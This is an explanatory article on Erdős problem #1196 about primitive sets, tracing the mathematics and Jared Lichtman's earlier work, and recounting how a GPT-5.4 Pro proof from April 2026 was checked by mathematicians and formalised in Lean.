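# Jared Duker Lichtman's response to the AI solution of Erdős problem #1196

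## Primitive sets and the two Erdős conjectures

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave Erdős problem #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI language model, and got back a proof, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The problem, which was still open, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had worked on such sets since 2018 and had got stuck on this problem. He checked the proof, called its method new, and joined Price and six others in writing a paper that extends it.

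Lichtman's standing came largely from his 2022 proof of a companion problem, #164. András Sárközy, who posed #1196 with two other mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine that year that #164 had "certainly seemed beyond reach" before the proof.

Paul Erdős, an itinerant Hungarian mathematician of the twentieth century, posed thousands of questions, as Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom created erdosproblems.com to collect them, and the problem numbers come from that site. Each problem there has a statement with references, a status and a comment thread where anyone can post a partial result or a correction. "Open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution, and a disclaimer asks readers to search the literature themselves before spending much effort on a problem. According to heise online's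 *Creative solution*, OpenAI employees announced in autumn 2025 that GPT-5 had solved several of the problems, and Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, then pointed out that the model had only found proofs already in print. A forgotten proof of #1196 was much less likely, since Lichtman knew its literature and had written a good part of it.

GPT-5.4 Pro is a large language model, a program that generates text in answer to a prompt. Price had access to it through a ChatGPT Pro subscription. It writes proofs in prose and formulas, which can contain errors that are hard to notice. Lean is a programming language in which people can write proofs explicitly enough for a computer to check every step. A person must still check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, part of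 a public collection of conjectures in Lean, contains a formal statement of #1196. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* now lists the problem as proved, with a proof verified in Lean.

### Primitive sets and their size

A primitive set is a set of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. The definition excludes 1 because 1 divides every whole number. For example, {4, 5, 6} is primitive, but {4, 5, 8} is not because 4 divides 8. The primes form an infinite primitive set, since a prime's only divisors are 1 and itself. For any x ≥ 1, the whole numbers greater than x and up to 2x also form a primitive set, because the smallest multiple of a member a, other than a itself, is 2a, which is greater than 2x.

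Primitive sets grew out of the much older classification of numbers as perfect or abundant. A number is perfect if its proper divisors add up to the number itself, as with 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and abundant if they add up to more. Lichtman (2022) recounts in *A Proof of the Erdős Primitive Set Conjecture* that Harold Davenport used sophisticated analysis to prove that the abundant numbers make up a definite positive share of all whole numbers. Erdős soon found an elementary proof that used only the perfect or abundant numbers with no smaller perfect or abundant divisor. These numbers form a primitive set. In the 1930s mathematicians began to study primitive sets for their own sake.

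Erdős observed in *Note on Sequences of Integers No One of Which Is Divisible by Any Other* (1935) that a primitive set contains at most n of the numbers up to 2n, or half of them. Every number is a power of 2 times an odd number, and only n odd numbers lie below 2n. Among n + 1 members, two would therefore share the same odd part, and the smaller would divide the larger. Sarvadaman Chowla, Davenport and Erdős had asked whether the share must tend to zero as one counts further, as it does for the primes. Abram Besicovitch showed that it need not, by building primitive sets whose share returns close to one half again and again, however far one counts. Felix Behrend and Erdős then proved that the share of any primitive set must also keep dropping back towards zero, so the share in Besicovitch's sets never settles on a single value.

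Erdős used a weighted sum instead. The Erdős sum of a primitive set A is the total of 1/(a log a) over all members a of A, with natural logarithms:

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a), summed over a in A.

For {4, 5, 6}, the three terms are 0.1803, 0.1243 and 0.0930, which sum to about 0.398. Small members contribute far more than large ones. The number 2 alone contributes 0.721, almost twice as much as 4, 5 and 6 together.

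The sum of 1/(n log n) over all whole numbers from 2 onwards grows without limit, but very slowly, at the rate of log log n. By the time n reaches 10^100, the total is still only about 6.2. With the heavier weight 1/n, even the sum over the primes would be infinite, so that weight could not measure their size.

In the same 1935 note, Erdős proved that there is a constant C such that f(A) ≤ C for every primitive set A, finite or infinite. This is stronger than saying that each sum converges, because the same C works for every set. The theorem did not determine the smallest such C or which set reaches it.

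### Problem #164: the largest possible sum

Erdős suspected that the answer was the primes. Problem #164, the Erdős primitive set conjecture, is the assertion that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes do. In symbols, with P for the set of primes,

f(A) ≤ f(P) = 1/(2 log 2) + 1/(3 log 3) + 1/(5 log 5) + … ≈ 1.6366

for every primitive set A. He put it tentatively. The text of a lecture he gave in Bombay in December 1974, Erdős, in *Problems and Results on Combinatorial Number Theory III*, introduces the formula with the single word "Perhaps" and adds that he had not been able to prove it. That text came out in 1976, so it predates the years that later papers usually give. Lichtman dates the conjecture to 1986, when Erdős repeated it in a lecture at Limoges, and Lichtman and Pomerance (2018), in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*, date it to 1988.

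Lichtman explains why a computer can't test the conjecture by adding up terms as far as some large x and ignoring the rest. The primes beyond x contribute an amount that shrinks slowly, like 1/log x. Worse, some primitive sets lie entirely beyond x and still have an Erdős sum close to 1, no matter how large x is, so the ignored terms can make up most of the total. The other conjecture is about how large the sum of those ignored terms can get.

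### Problem #1196: sets of large numbers

Suppose one forbids small numbers and admits only primitive sets whose members are all at least x. As x grows the rule gets stricter, so the largest possible Erdős sum can only go down or stay where it is. Erdős, Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that it comes down to 1. More exactly, problem #1196 is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, however small, there is an x such that

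f(A) < 1 + ε for every primitive set A with all members at least x.

Mathematicians usually shorten this to f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1), where o(1) is an error that tends to 0 as x grows. The error may depend on x but not on A. Google DeepMind's Lean statement makes this explicit by requiring a single error function for all primitive sets.

A family of examples shows that the limit cannot be below 1. For each k, the set of all numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, is primitive, because multiplying a member by any integer greater than 1 gives a number with more than k prime factors. For k = 1 the set is the primes, and for k = 2 it is 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and so on. The smallest member is 2 to the power k, so for large enough k the whole set lies above any given x. Lichtman proved in 2020 that the Erdős sums of these sets tend to 1 as k grows, so there are primitive sets arbitrarily far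 out with sums as close to 1 as one likes.

The sum approaches 1 very quickly as k grows. *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the joint paper that followed the AI proof, quotes a 2024 formula by Ofir Gorodetsky, Lichtman and a third co-author, in which the sum for large k falls short of 1 by about 0.0656 × k² / 2ᵏ. At k = 20 that is roughly 0.00003. However, these examples don't exclude the possibility that some other set of huge numbers has a sum of, say, 1.2. Ruling that out was the open part of the problem.

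The other half of the answer is that the three authors wanted the conjecture for a question about divisibility chains. A divisibility chain is a sequence of whole numbers in which each divides the next, such as 2, 6, 12, 60. A primitive set contains at most one member of any such chain, since of any two members the smaller divides the larger. In *On Divisibility Properties of Sequences of Integers*, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi (1966) studied sets that are far from primitive, for which the sum of 1/(a log a) over members a up to x remains about c log log x as x grows, for some positive c. They proved that every such set contains an infinite divisibility chain that, for infinitely many x, has at least a fixed fraction of c log log x members up to x. Lichtman says their work gives a fraction of about 0.56. They asked whether the fraction could be 1 but could not decide, and the question is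 now problem #1217 on Bloom's site.

Problem #1196 was meant to be a route to long divisibility chains. Suppose the longest such chain in a finite set of large numbers has h members. The members that no other member divides form a primitive set. Removing them and repeating the process empties the set after h rounds, so the original set splits into h primitive layers. If #1196 holds, each layer has an Erdős sum of at most about 1, and the sum for the whole set is at most about h. The set therefore contains a chain at least about as long as its Erdős sum. With a bound of 1.2 instead of 1, the guaranteed length would be a sixth shorter. The examples with k prime factors show that the bound cannot be lower than 1.

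The argument produces a different finite chain for each stretch of the number line, but #1217 requires a single infinite chain. Alexeev and colleagues found no obvious way to combine the finite chains and proved #1217 by another route. The original authors had written only that the result "would probably follow" from their new conjecture.

That remark also settles when they posed #1196, which published accounts date to 1966, 1968 or 1970. The confusion is understandable, because Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi used the title *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers* twice. The 1966 paper contains the question about chains, #1217, but not #1196. The conjecture about large numbers, #1196, appears in the second paper, a survey of their recent results for a 1968 number theory colloquium in Debrecen, Hungary, which was published in the proceedings two years later (Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi,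 1970). Alexeev and colleagues date both conjectures to 1966 in their abstract, which is right for #1217, but their bibliography points to the 1970 volume for #1196. The best date for #1196 is therefore 1968, with publication in 1970, and the problem was about 58 years old when Price typed it in.

### How the two problems differ

Both conjectures give an upper bound for the same sum, so they are easy to confuse. In #164, the result depends mostly on the small numbers. The primes 2, 3 and 5 alone have an Erdős sum of 1.149, about 70 percent of the sum for all the primes. The conjecture also specifies which set has the largest sum, and its inequality has no error term.

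Problem #1196 excludes small numbers, and without them the primes do poorly. The primes above one million have an Erdős sum of only about 0.07, and the million consecutive integers from one million to two million have a sum of about 0.05. The numbers with exactly 20 prime factors also all exceed one million, but their sum is almost exactly 1. They are sparse, but there are infinitely many of them, and the weight 1/(a log a) decreases so slowly that the large ones still contribute substantially to the sum.

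Neither conjecture implies the other. Proving #164 bounds the sum for every primitive set by 1.6366, which is too weak for sets of large numbers, while #1196 gives no bound for sets that contain 2 or 3. Lichtman's methods for #164 did lower the bound for sets of large numbers to about 1.399, still 40 percent above the conjectured value. This remained the best known bound until April 2026.

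## Lichtman's work on primitive sets, 2018 to 2025

Lichtman came across problem #164 in 2018, in his last year as an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and proved it about four years later. Carl Pomerance, his adviser there, had already retired. According to Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student’s Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture* (2022), a former student of Pomerance's said that Pomerance in effect came out of retirement to work with Lichtman. Their joint paper is dated 30 June 2018, and Pomerance presented the work at a conference in Georgia that October (*The Erdős conjecture on primitive sets*, 2018).

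Lichtman went on to Cambridge and then Oxford for a doctorate with James Maynard and Joni Teräväinen. He spent most of his time there on other questions about primes. He worked on #164 during evenings, weekends and vacations, according to Leiden Science Magazine's *A modest person, yet bold mathematician*. He posted the proof in February 2022, to the "complete shock" of Maynard, who knew that he had been thinking about the problem on the side. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jared Duker Lichtman* dates the doctorate to 2023 and lists the thesis as *Topics in Multiplicative Number Theory*.

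Some accounts from 2026 mention seven years instead of four. BestHub's *How a 23‑Year‑Old Outsider Cracked a 60‑Year‑Old Math Conjecture Using ChatGPT* says Lichtman reached the bound of 1.399 for #1196 "after seven years of work". The dates of his papers rule that out, because the bound is in the same paper as the proof of #164, and he posted that paper less than four years after finishing his first one on primitive sets. The figure probably comes from Lichtman's remark in April 2026 that he had been thinking about #1196 for the past seven years. More than half of those years came after the bound of 1.399. He was also working on other problems. In *Research articles*, he lists 28 papers, including several recent ones on the abc conjecture, a famous problem about sums of whole numbers.

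### The method inherited from Erdős

Lichtman's early results on upper bounds all start from an argument in Erdős's 1935 note. The argument assigns to each member a of a primitive set the multiples ab in which every prime factor of b is at least as large as the largest prime factor of a. These include a itself, since b can be 1.

The set {4, 5, 6} shows how this works. For 4, the number b can be anything, since no prime is smaller than 2. The family is all the multiples of 4, and it takes up 1/4 of the whole numbers. For 6, the largest prime factor is 3, so b must be odd. The family is 6, 18, 30, 42 and so on, which is 1/12 of the whole numbers. For 5, b must have no factor of 2 or 3, and a third of all numbers pass that test. The family of 5 therefore takes up a third of 1/5, or 1/15. In general, if P(a) is the largest prime factor of a, the share of the whole numbers in the family, its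 density, is

(1/a) × the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p smaller than P(a).

The three densities add up to 1/4 + 1/15 + 1/12 = 0.4. Adding them makes sense only because the families do not overlap. A number lies in the family of a exactly when its list of prime factors, in ascending order, begins with the prime factors of a. The number 60 is a multiple of 4, 5 and 6, but it belongs only to the family of 4, because its list is 2, 2, 3, 5, which begins with 2, 2 and not with 2, 3 or with 5. If a number lay in the families of two members, its list would begin with the factors of each, so the member with fewer factors would divide the other, which cannot happen in a primitive set. Lichtman compares the arrangement to a dictionary, with primes in place of letters.

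For any primitive set, then, the densities of the families add up to at most 1. A theorem that Franz Mertens proved in the nineteenth century connects this to the Erdős sum. For large x, the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes below x is close to 1/(e^γ log x), where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant and e^γ ≈ 1.781. The density of the family of a is therefore about 1/(e^γ a log P(a)), and

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a) ≤ Σ 1/(a log P(a)) ≈ e^γ × (total density of the families) ≤ e^γ.

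The first inequality replaces log a by log P(a), which equals log a when a is prime but can be much smaller otherwise, making the bound too large. For {4, 5, 6} the method gives about 1.781 × 0.4 = 0.71, although the true sum is 0.398. Most of the excess comes from 4, since log 4 is twice log 2.

The approximation from Mertens' theorem is poor for small primes, so turning this sketch into an exact bound took some care. Lichtman and Pomerance recount that Erdős's original argument gave an upper bound of 2.886, that Robin lowered this to 2.77, and that Erdős and Zhang reached 1.84 by a different method. Another author had published a short argument for e^γ, but they found it incomplete. Their paper proves that f(A) < e^γ for every primitive set A, a bound about 9 percent above the sum for the primes.

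### Erdős-strong primes

The same paper's plan for closing the gap is to group the members of a primitive set by their smallest prime factor, so that 15 and 21 go with 3, and 35 goes with 5. Lichtman and Pomerance call a prime p Erdős-strong if no primitive set of numbers with least prime factor p has a larger Erdős sum than p alone. If every prime is Erdős-strong, each group contributes at most 1/(p log p), and #164 follows.

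The families give a test for this. Suppose a primitive set consists of numbers with least prime factor p but does not contain p. All its families then lie among the numbers with least prime factor p, whose density is 1/p times the product of (1 − 1/q) over the primes q smaller than p. The Erdős sum is less than e^γ times that density. So p is Erdős-strong whenever

e^γ × the product of (1 − 1/q) over all primes q < p is at most 1/log p.

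For p = 3, the left side is 0.891 and the right side is 0.910, so 3 passes. For p = 2, there are no smaller primes, so the left side is 1.781. The right side is 1.443, so 2 fails. Lichtman and Pomerance checked by computer that all of the first hundred million primes except 2 pass.

Infinitely many of the remaining primes fail the test, and this has been proved without any unproved assumption. The two sides are almost equal for large p, by Mertens' theorem, so which is larger depends on fine irregularities in the primes. With Greg Martin, the two showed that 99.999973 percent of primes pass, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and a further hypothesis of the same kind. The first failure after 2 may lie near 1.9 × 10²¹⁵, far beyond the reach of any search. When a prime fails, the method cannot settle whether it is Erdős-strong. Still, Lichtman later wrote that the failures "perhaps"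 suggested that #164 was false, or beyond the tools available.

The plan did yield a bound close to #164 for many sets. If a primitive set contains no multiple of 8, its Erdős sum is less than the primes' sum plus 0.0000003. Lichtman, Pomerance and Tsz Ho Chan also proved #164 in full for sets that meet the stricter condition that no member divides the product of two others.

### A conjecture that fails at six prime factors

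In 2013 William Banks and Greg Martin proposed a much broader version of #164. Zhang had shown in 1993 that the primes have a larger Erdős sum than the numbers with exactly k prime factors, for any k greater than 1. Banks and Martin conjectured that the sum keeps falling as k grows. They also conjectured that the numbers with exactly k prime factors have the largest sum among all primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors, and that both statements stay true if only prime factors from a chosen list are allowed. The second statement is #164 when k = 1 and all primes are allowed.

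Adding the terms directly is a bad way to test this, because for products of four primes, the terms up to 10¹² make up less than half of the sum. In *Almost primes and the Banks-Martin conjecture*, Lichtman (2019) instead used the fact that 1/(n log n) is the integral of n⁻ˢ over s from 1 to infinity. The Erdős sums can then be computed from sums of n⁻ˢ, which reduce to sums over primes. For example, if P(s) is the sum of p⁻ˢ over all primes p, then P(s)² counts every product of two different primes twice and every square of a prime once, so (P(s)² + P(2s))/2 counts each product of two primes exactly once. Similar formulas hold for products of k primes, for every k, and a few lines of code then give the Erdős sums to twenty digits.

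| Number of prime factors | Erdős sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63662 |
| 2 | 1.14482 |
| 3 | 1.03084 |
| 4 | 0.99734 |
| 5 | 0.98888 |
| 6 | 0.98875 |
| 7 | 0.99102 |
| 8 | 0.99354 |
| 9 | 0.99562 |
| 10 | 0.99715 |

The sums fall until k = 6 and then rise. Paul Kinlaw checked the figures independently with different software. Lichtman also proved that k = 6 gives the smallest sum, by computing the cases up to k = 20 and showing that the sum stays above 0.991 for every larger k. The broader claim is also false, because numbers with seven prime factors all have at least six, yet their sum is larger than the sum for numbers with exactly six.

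The prime 2 seems to cause the problem. When Lichtman repeated the experiment with odd numbers only, the sums fell steadily up to k = 20. He therefore proposed a revised Banks–Martin conjecture, which keeps the claim about all primitive sets but allows only odd primes as factors.

The 2019 paper also proves that the sums tend to 1. In the limit, the even and odd members each contribute one half. More generally, if the members are grouped by remainder on division by q, each of the q groups contributes the same share.

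### The proof of #164

By then there were good reasons to think that #164, if true, held only by a narrow margin. If one replaces 1/(a log a) by 1/(a(log a + h)), the primes no longer have the largest sum once h exceeds about 1.04. Banks and Martin also showed that the primes have the largest sum of a⁻ˢ only when s is at least about 1.14, which rules out the natural strategy of proving this for every s above 1 and then integrating.

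Lichtman recalled in June 2022 that he had tried several approaches before going back to Erdős's 1935 argument. He saw that the argument was efficient for primes and for numbers with only small prime factors, but crude for composite numbers with a large prime factor. During a lockdown winter, he found a way around the cases where it was crude.

The first inequality discards a factor equal to the logarithm of a number's largest prime factor divided by the logarithm of the number itself. This factor is 1/6 for 64 = 2⁶, 0.72 for 618 = 2 × 3 × 103, and 0.87 for 206 = 2 × 103. Restoring it improves the bound least for numbers like 206, which are composite but close in size to their largest prime factor. A primitive set made up mostly of such numbers might have a sum near 1.781, but Lichtman proved that the families of such a set cannot fill the number line.

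Let v measure how far a number a is from its largest prime factor P(a), with a = P(a)^(1+v). For 618, v is about 0.39. Suppose every member of a primitive set is composite and has v below some limit V less than 1. Then, apart from small corrections for small primes, the families have a total density of at most √V instead of 1. If V is 0.04, they cover at most about a fifth of the whole numbers.

The reason is that there is room for extra families. The ordinary family of 618 contains the numbers 618b where every prime factor of b is at least 103. Extra families come from also multiplying by a number c whose prime factors are all at least 3, the second-largest prime factor of 618, and less than 3 to the power 1/√V. With V = 0.4 that cutoff is about 5.7, so c can contain 3s and 5s. For example, c = 5 gives the family of numbers 618 × 5 × b = 3090b, with the same condition on b.

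Lichtman showed that these extra families do not overlap with one another or with the ordinary ones. If the family of 618c overlapped with that of another member, a′, then comparing their ordered lists of prime factors shows that the largest prime factor of a′ must be one of the primes in c, which are only moderately larger than 3. But the largest prime factor of every member of the set is far above its other prime factors, and the cutoff for c is low enough that both conditions cannot hold.

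Each extra family is a copy of an ordinary one multiplied by c, so it has 1/c times the density. By Mertens' theorem, the sum of 1/c over all permitted c is about 1/√V, so all the families together have about 1/√V times the density of the ordinary ones. Since the total density is at most 1, the ordinary ones have density at most about √V. Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that the extra multiples "grow like weeds and take over some of the space".

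This step uses primitivity more fully than Erdős's argument, which requires only that no member lies in the family of another. The set {3, 6} meets that condition although 3 divides 6, because 6 = 3 × 2 and 2 is smaller than 3. Lichtman showed that sets with only this weaker property can have Erdős sums arbitrarily close to e^γ, even if all their members are very large.

It remains to combine the density limit with the factor 1/(1 + v) that each member gets back. The worst set would have as much density as possible at small values of v, where there is least to recover. The density up to v is at most √v, and √v grows at the rate 1/(2√v), so the worst case is

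∫₀¹ dv / (2√v (1 + v)) = ∫₀¹ du / (1 + u²) = π/4 ≈ 0.785,

with the substitution u = √v. The older method therefore overestimates the possible contribution of composite numbers, and one can multiply its bound by π/4.

If a primitive set does not contain the odd prime p, the sum over its members with least prime factor p is less than 0.901 times the sum for p alone. Every odd prime is therefore Erdős-strong, including those that failed the earlier test. Lichtman could not prove the same for 2. He showed that a primitive set of even numbers without 2 has a sum below 0.80, but the proof would need a bound of 0.72, the sum for 2 alone.

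He proved #164 anyway by treating two cases. If the set contains 2, all its other members are odd, and the result for odd primes finishes the proof. If it does not contain 2, his bound of 0.80 left open whether the even members could contribute more than 2 would have. But each odd prime in the set excludes its even multiples. A set that contains 3, for example, can't contain 6 or 12. If an odd prime p is missing, the set can contain odd numbers with least prime factor p and even numbers whose smallest odd prime factor is p. Each of these two groups contributes at most about 0.9 times as much as p would, and usually less. Lichtman added up the worst case over all odd primes, with adjustments for powers of 2, and got 1.595.

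The sum for the primes is 1.6366, so the margin was about 0.04. Maynard wondered whether it was luck that the result was "numerically just enough". The proof needs no advanced machinery, and in principle someone could have found it decades earlier. It appeared in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2023, with a dedication to Pomerance.

### The bound of 1.399 for problem #1196

The same paper contains the first substantial progress on #1196. Suppose every member of a primitive set is at least x, for some very large x. Members with few prime factors then contribute almost nothing, because the sum over numbers with any fixed number of prime factors converges, and only the terms from x onward remain. Lichtman groups the other members by the product of their k smallest prime factors, for some large k. The families of these products do not overlap, so their densities add to at most 1. Within almost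 every group, the saving of π/4 applies and the errors in Mertens' theorem become negligible. The total is at most e^γ × π/4 ≈ 1.399, plus an error that vanishes as x grows.

To reach 1 this way, Lichtman would have needed a factor of e^−γ ≈ 0.561 instead of 0.785. A higher cutoff for the extra multipliers c would have lowered the factor, but he noted that 1/√V was the largest exponent his proof of non-overlap allowed.

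*On Erdős sums of almost primes* (Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong, 2023) explains where the number 0.561 comes from. It shows that the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors is close to e^γ times a weighted average of log P(n)/log n over those numbers. As k grows, this average tends to e^−γ, about 0.561, so the sum tends to 1. For these sets, the whole excess of 1.781 over 1 therefore comes from the first inequality in Erdős's method, which replaces log a by log P(a). Proving #1196 along the same lines would require showing that no primitive set of large numbers has a higher average, and Lichtman's argument about extra families gives only a bound of 0.785.

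The paper's main result is the precise rate at which the sums approach 1. Gorodetsky and colleagues proved that the sums increase towards 1 for large k, the opposite of what Banks and Martin had predicted. The odd members' share decreases towards one half for large k, as the revised conjecture requires. The even members' share approaches one half from below, and more slowly, so the total still increases. This explained a pattern that Lichtman had seen in the numbers in 2019 but could not account for.

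### What was open in early 2026

Three questions from this work were still open when Price turned to #1196. One was #1196 itself, where the proved bound was 1.399 and the conjectured bound was 1. Another was whether 2 is Erdős-strong. Problem #164 no longer depended on the answer, but a positive one would have given a more direct proof of #164, prime by prime, without the trade-off between even members and odd primes.

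The revised Banks–Martin conjecture was the most ambitious of the three. Lichtman's theorem on odd primes settled the case k = 1, and Banks and Martin had proved their statement for lists of primes whose reciprocals add up to less than 1.74. Only numerical evidence supported the conjecture for larger k and all odd primes. Lichtman had pointed out in the paper on #164 that the revised conjecture would imply #1196.

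Lichtman had suspected since graduate school that such problems were related. He told Scientific American in 2026 that they were "kind of clustered together" and had "some kind of unifying feel to them". The technique they shared was Erdős's method of non-overlapping families, but after 2022 nobody had managed to use it to improve the bound for #1196.

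## April 2026: how the AI solution reached Lichtman and was checked

Price knew nothing of this history when he gave #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro on the afternoon of Monday 13 April 2026. The date comes from *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), an episode of the BBC programme More or Less. "I didn't know what the problem was," Price told Scientific American. He sometimes gave the model Erdős problems to see what it would come up with. He lived in southwest England and had not been to university, according to Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026).

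He had some practice, because late in 2025 he and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, had begun giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's site. Their results prompted many similar attempts, and an AI researcher gave him and Barreto each a ChatGPT Pro subscription so they could continue.

### The prompt and the run

A commenter copied Price's prompt from his shared chat into an online discussion, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, started by pr337h4m. Price told the model not to search the internet and described the task as a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". He asked for a full, unconditional proof or disproof, meaning one that did not assume any statement then unproved, such as the Riemann hypothesis. After stating the problem, he reminded the model that the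 argument might need creative and novel elements. Apart from the problem statement, the only mathematics in the prompt is the label "number theory and primitive sets". The prompt contains no suggested method and no indication of whether the conjecture is true.

The ban on searching kept the model from looking up a published proof. Another commenter pointed out that the ban could not remove what the model had learned in training, though nobody knew of an earlier proof of #1196. Someone else in the discussion thought the ban had also helped by keeping the model from reading that experts had failed, which is plausible, but nobody there tested it.

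The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds and returned a single answer. Price wrote on the erdosproblems.com forum that this was a "one-shot (supposed) solution", unlike problem #851, which had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning time. Someone who prompts a model to continue 20 times can influence the result at every step, if only by deciding when to stop. For #1196, Price chose the problem, wrote the prompt and noticed that the answer looked right. Alexeev and colleagues accordingly call the run "autonomous" in their paper's AI disclosure.

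The shared chat also includes a summary of the model's reasoning. Tao read it and described it on Bloom's forum as chaotic, though he added that human mathematicians often start out the same way. Early on, the model came upon the general kind of argument that eventually worked. Halfway through, it dropped that idea, tried quite different directions and at one point began looking for counterexamples, before returning to the original idea. The summary does not mention the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool of number theory on which the finished proof depends, so the most interesting step is missing. A computer scientist on the forum continued the chat and asked the model where the idea had come from. Tao found the answer somewhat helpful but inconclusive on the most critical points. A model's later account of its own reasoning is also generated text, and it may not match what happened during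 the run.

Tao also worried about survivor bias. People were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes, so Price's run might have been lucky. Tao suggested running the model on #1196 several more times without internet access and reporting the failures too. Arb Research, a research consultancy, sent him ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem, made with a request not to search.

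Eight of the ten runs produced a claimed proof, in 38 to 67 minutes. One of the other two stopped after about two minutes, possibly because of a bug. Tao had only read the outputs quickly when he reported this, but Alexeev and colleagues later refer to several of them as proofs of #1196. The arguments differed somewhat from the one in Price's run. So the model could solve this problem fairly reliably, and Price did not need unusual luck once he had chosen it. The ten runs can't be used to estimate how many other open problems the model would have failed on, because Arb Research picked #1196 after the model had already solved it.

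They also don't show how much the wording of the prompt mattered. Price called it "clever" on the BBC programme, and some commenters thought that asking for creativity had helped. In his description of the ten runs, Tao mentions only the request not to search.

### From Price to Lichtman

Price first checked the proof by asking another run of the model to verify it, and that run found no errors. Castelvecchi writes that Price and Barreto did this routinely, having ChatGPT look for errors in its own proofs and try again until it found none. Language models miss many errors and flag some that do not exist.

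A second run of the same model is likely to miss the same errors as the first. Repeated checking and correction can make this worse, because it removes the errors the model can detect and leaves the ones it can't. In this case the first answer passed the check. That was weak evidence that the proof was correct, but it gave Price, who wasn't trained to judge the argument himself, some reason to show it to other people.

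Price sent it to Barreto, then in his second year at Cambridge, who realised that the result was special and alerted experts. Several reports leave Barreto out and go straight from Price to Lichtman, but according to More or Less, Price sent the solution to "his mathematician friend Kevin", who sent it on to Lichtman. Lichtman's account fits this. He recalled waking up to an email which said that an "essentially amateur mathematician" had run GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem and got a possible solution. Price probably wouldn't have described himself that way. On the programme, Lichtman did not name the sender, so the evidence that Barreto wrote the email is mainly the presenter's account.

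### Lichtman's first reading

Lichtman had already tried to interest AI researchers in the problem. He wrote on Bloom's forum that he had periodically asked Noam Brown at OpenAI, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, about a plan to extend his proof of #164 from a number's two largest prime factors to its k largest. The plan turned the question into a k-dimensional optimisation problem that looked very complicated in general, and results for small k had been mixed. He now read in the email that someone he did not know had solved #1196 with one prompt.

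Lichtman told More or Less that he was "immediately very skeptical", and the text added to his doubts because it looked "very, very raw and very unstructured". After he had sifted through it for about an hour, it was "pretty clear that it was correct and the idea was very nice". He said that he was instantly happy and started working on the related problems that he had long suspected belonged together. When the presenter asked whether he was upset, he compared the situation to a colleague solving a problem one cares about, which nobody would expect to upset a mathematician.

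He gave that interview about a month later, and he may have remembered the sequence as tidier than it was. In April he was less complimentary about the model, telling Scientific American that "the raw output of ChatGPT's proof was actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it and understand what it meant.

The two accounts are compatible if "poor" refers to the writing. In the two interviews, Lichtman did not mention having to repair any mathematical error. Tao complained more specifically on the forum that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to dwell on routine parts of an argument and give little emphasis to the most original parts. A reader must then work out which few lines matter, which is much easier for someone who knows what is routine in the field. Lichtman and Tao later shortened the proof to bring out its main idea.

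Lichtman's reading was much better evidence than the model's check of its own proof, because he knew the problem as well as anyone and began by doubting the solution. Still, someone who spends an hour on a badly written proof can miss a gap. The published argument for the bound e^γ had also looked like a proof, but it was incomplete.

How much credit the expert reader deserves depends on what counts as solving the problem. The model found the argument, and no one has reported that a human had to supply a missing step. But Price could not have established that it was correct, and without Lichtman or someone like him the text might have stayed an unverified claim on a forum. When Tao announced the paper by Alexeev and colleagues in May, he distinguished between generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it (writing it up coherently and relating it to earlier work and future questions).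 He wrote that AI tools had made the first two extremely fast in this case, but that the third remained slow and needed human experts.

### The discussion on erdosproblems.com

Price posted the solution on Bloom's site, which warns that nobody verifies the comments, so a lack of objections there would have been weak evidence that the solution was correct. Better evidence came from mathematicians who analyzed and reconstructed the argument.

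The original argument uses the weight 1/(a log a), which fits the method only approximately, and this produces the small error term in the result. Tao conjectured that a slightly different weight would fit exactly. George Lowther proved that such a weight exists, and Will Sawin and Barreto independently found a formula for it. With the new weight, the total over any primitive set is at most 1, with no error term. The two weights are almost equal for large numbers, so #1196 follows. Another contributor recast the proof as a flow through a network of numbers, where the whole argument is a comparison of what enters a region with what leaves it.

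All these versions rely on the same central idea, so they would all have failed if it had been wrong. But they use different calculations, so a slip in one of the original output's estimates would not have carried over to all of them. Once several specialists had derived the result in their own ways, a hidden mistake was unlikely.

### The Lean version

A computer, rather than a human reader, did the last check, using a version of the proof written in Lean. Math, Inc., a California start-up, makes an AI program called Gauss that translates written mathematics into Lean. Castelvecchi writes that Barreto used the company's software to produce the Lean version of the proof of #1196. Alexeev and colleagues credit the resulting code to the company, which published it as *Primitive Sets Above x in Lean*. The code was available by early May, about three weeks after Price's run.

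Gauss was already handling much longer proofs. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) describes the formalisation of proofs by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators, which established the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A human team had already written a detailed plan and much of the code for dimension 8, and Gauss finished that case in five days. It then formalised the proof for dimension 24 from the original paper in two weeks. The two formalisations total about 200,000 lines. Castelvecchi notes that most current research is still hard to put into Lean, and that #1196 was one of the rare cases where software could do it automatically.

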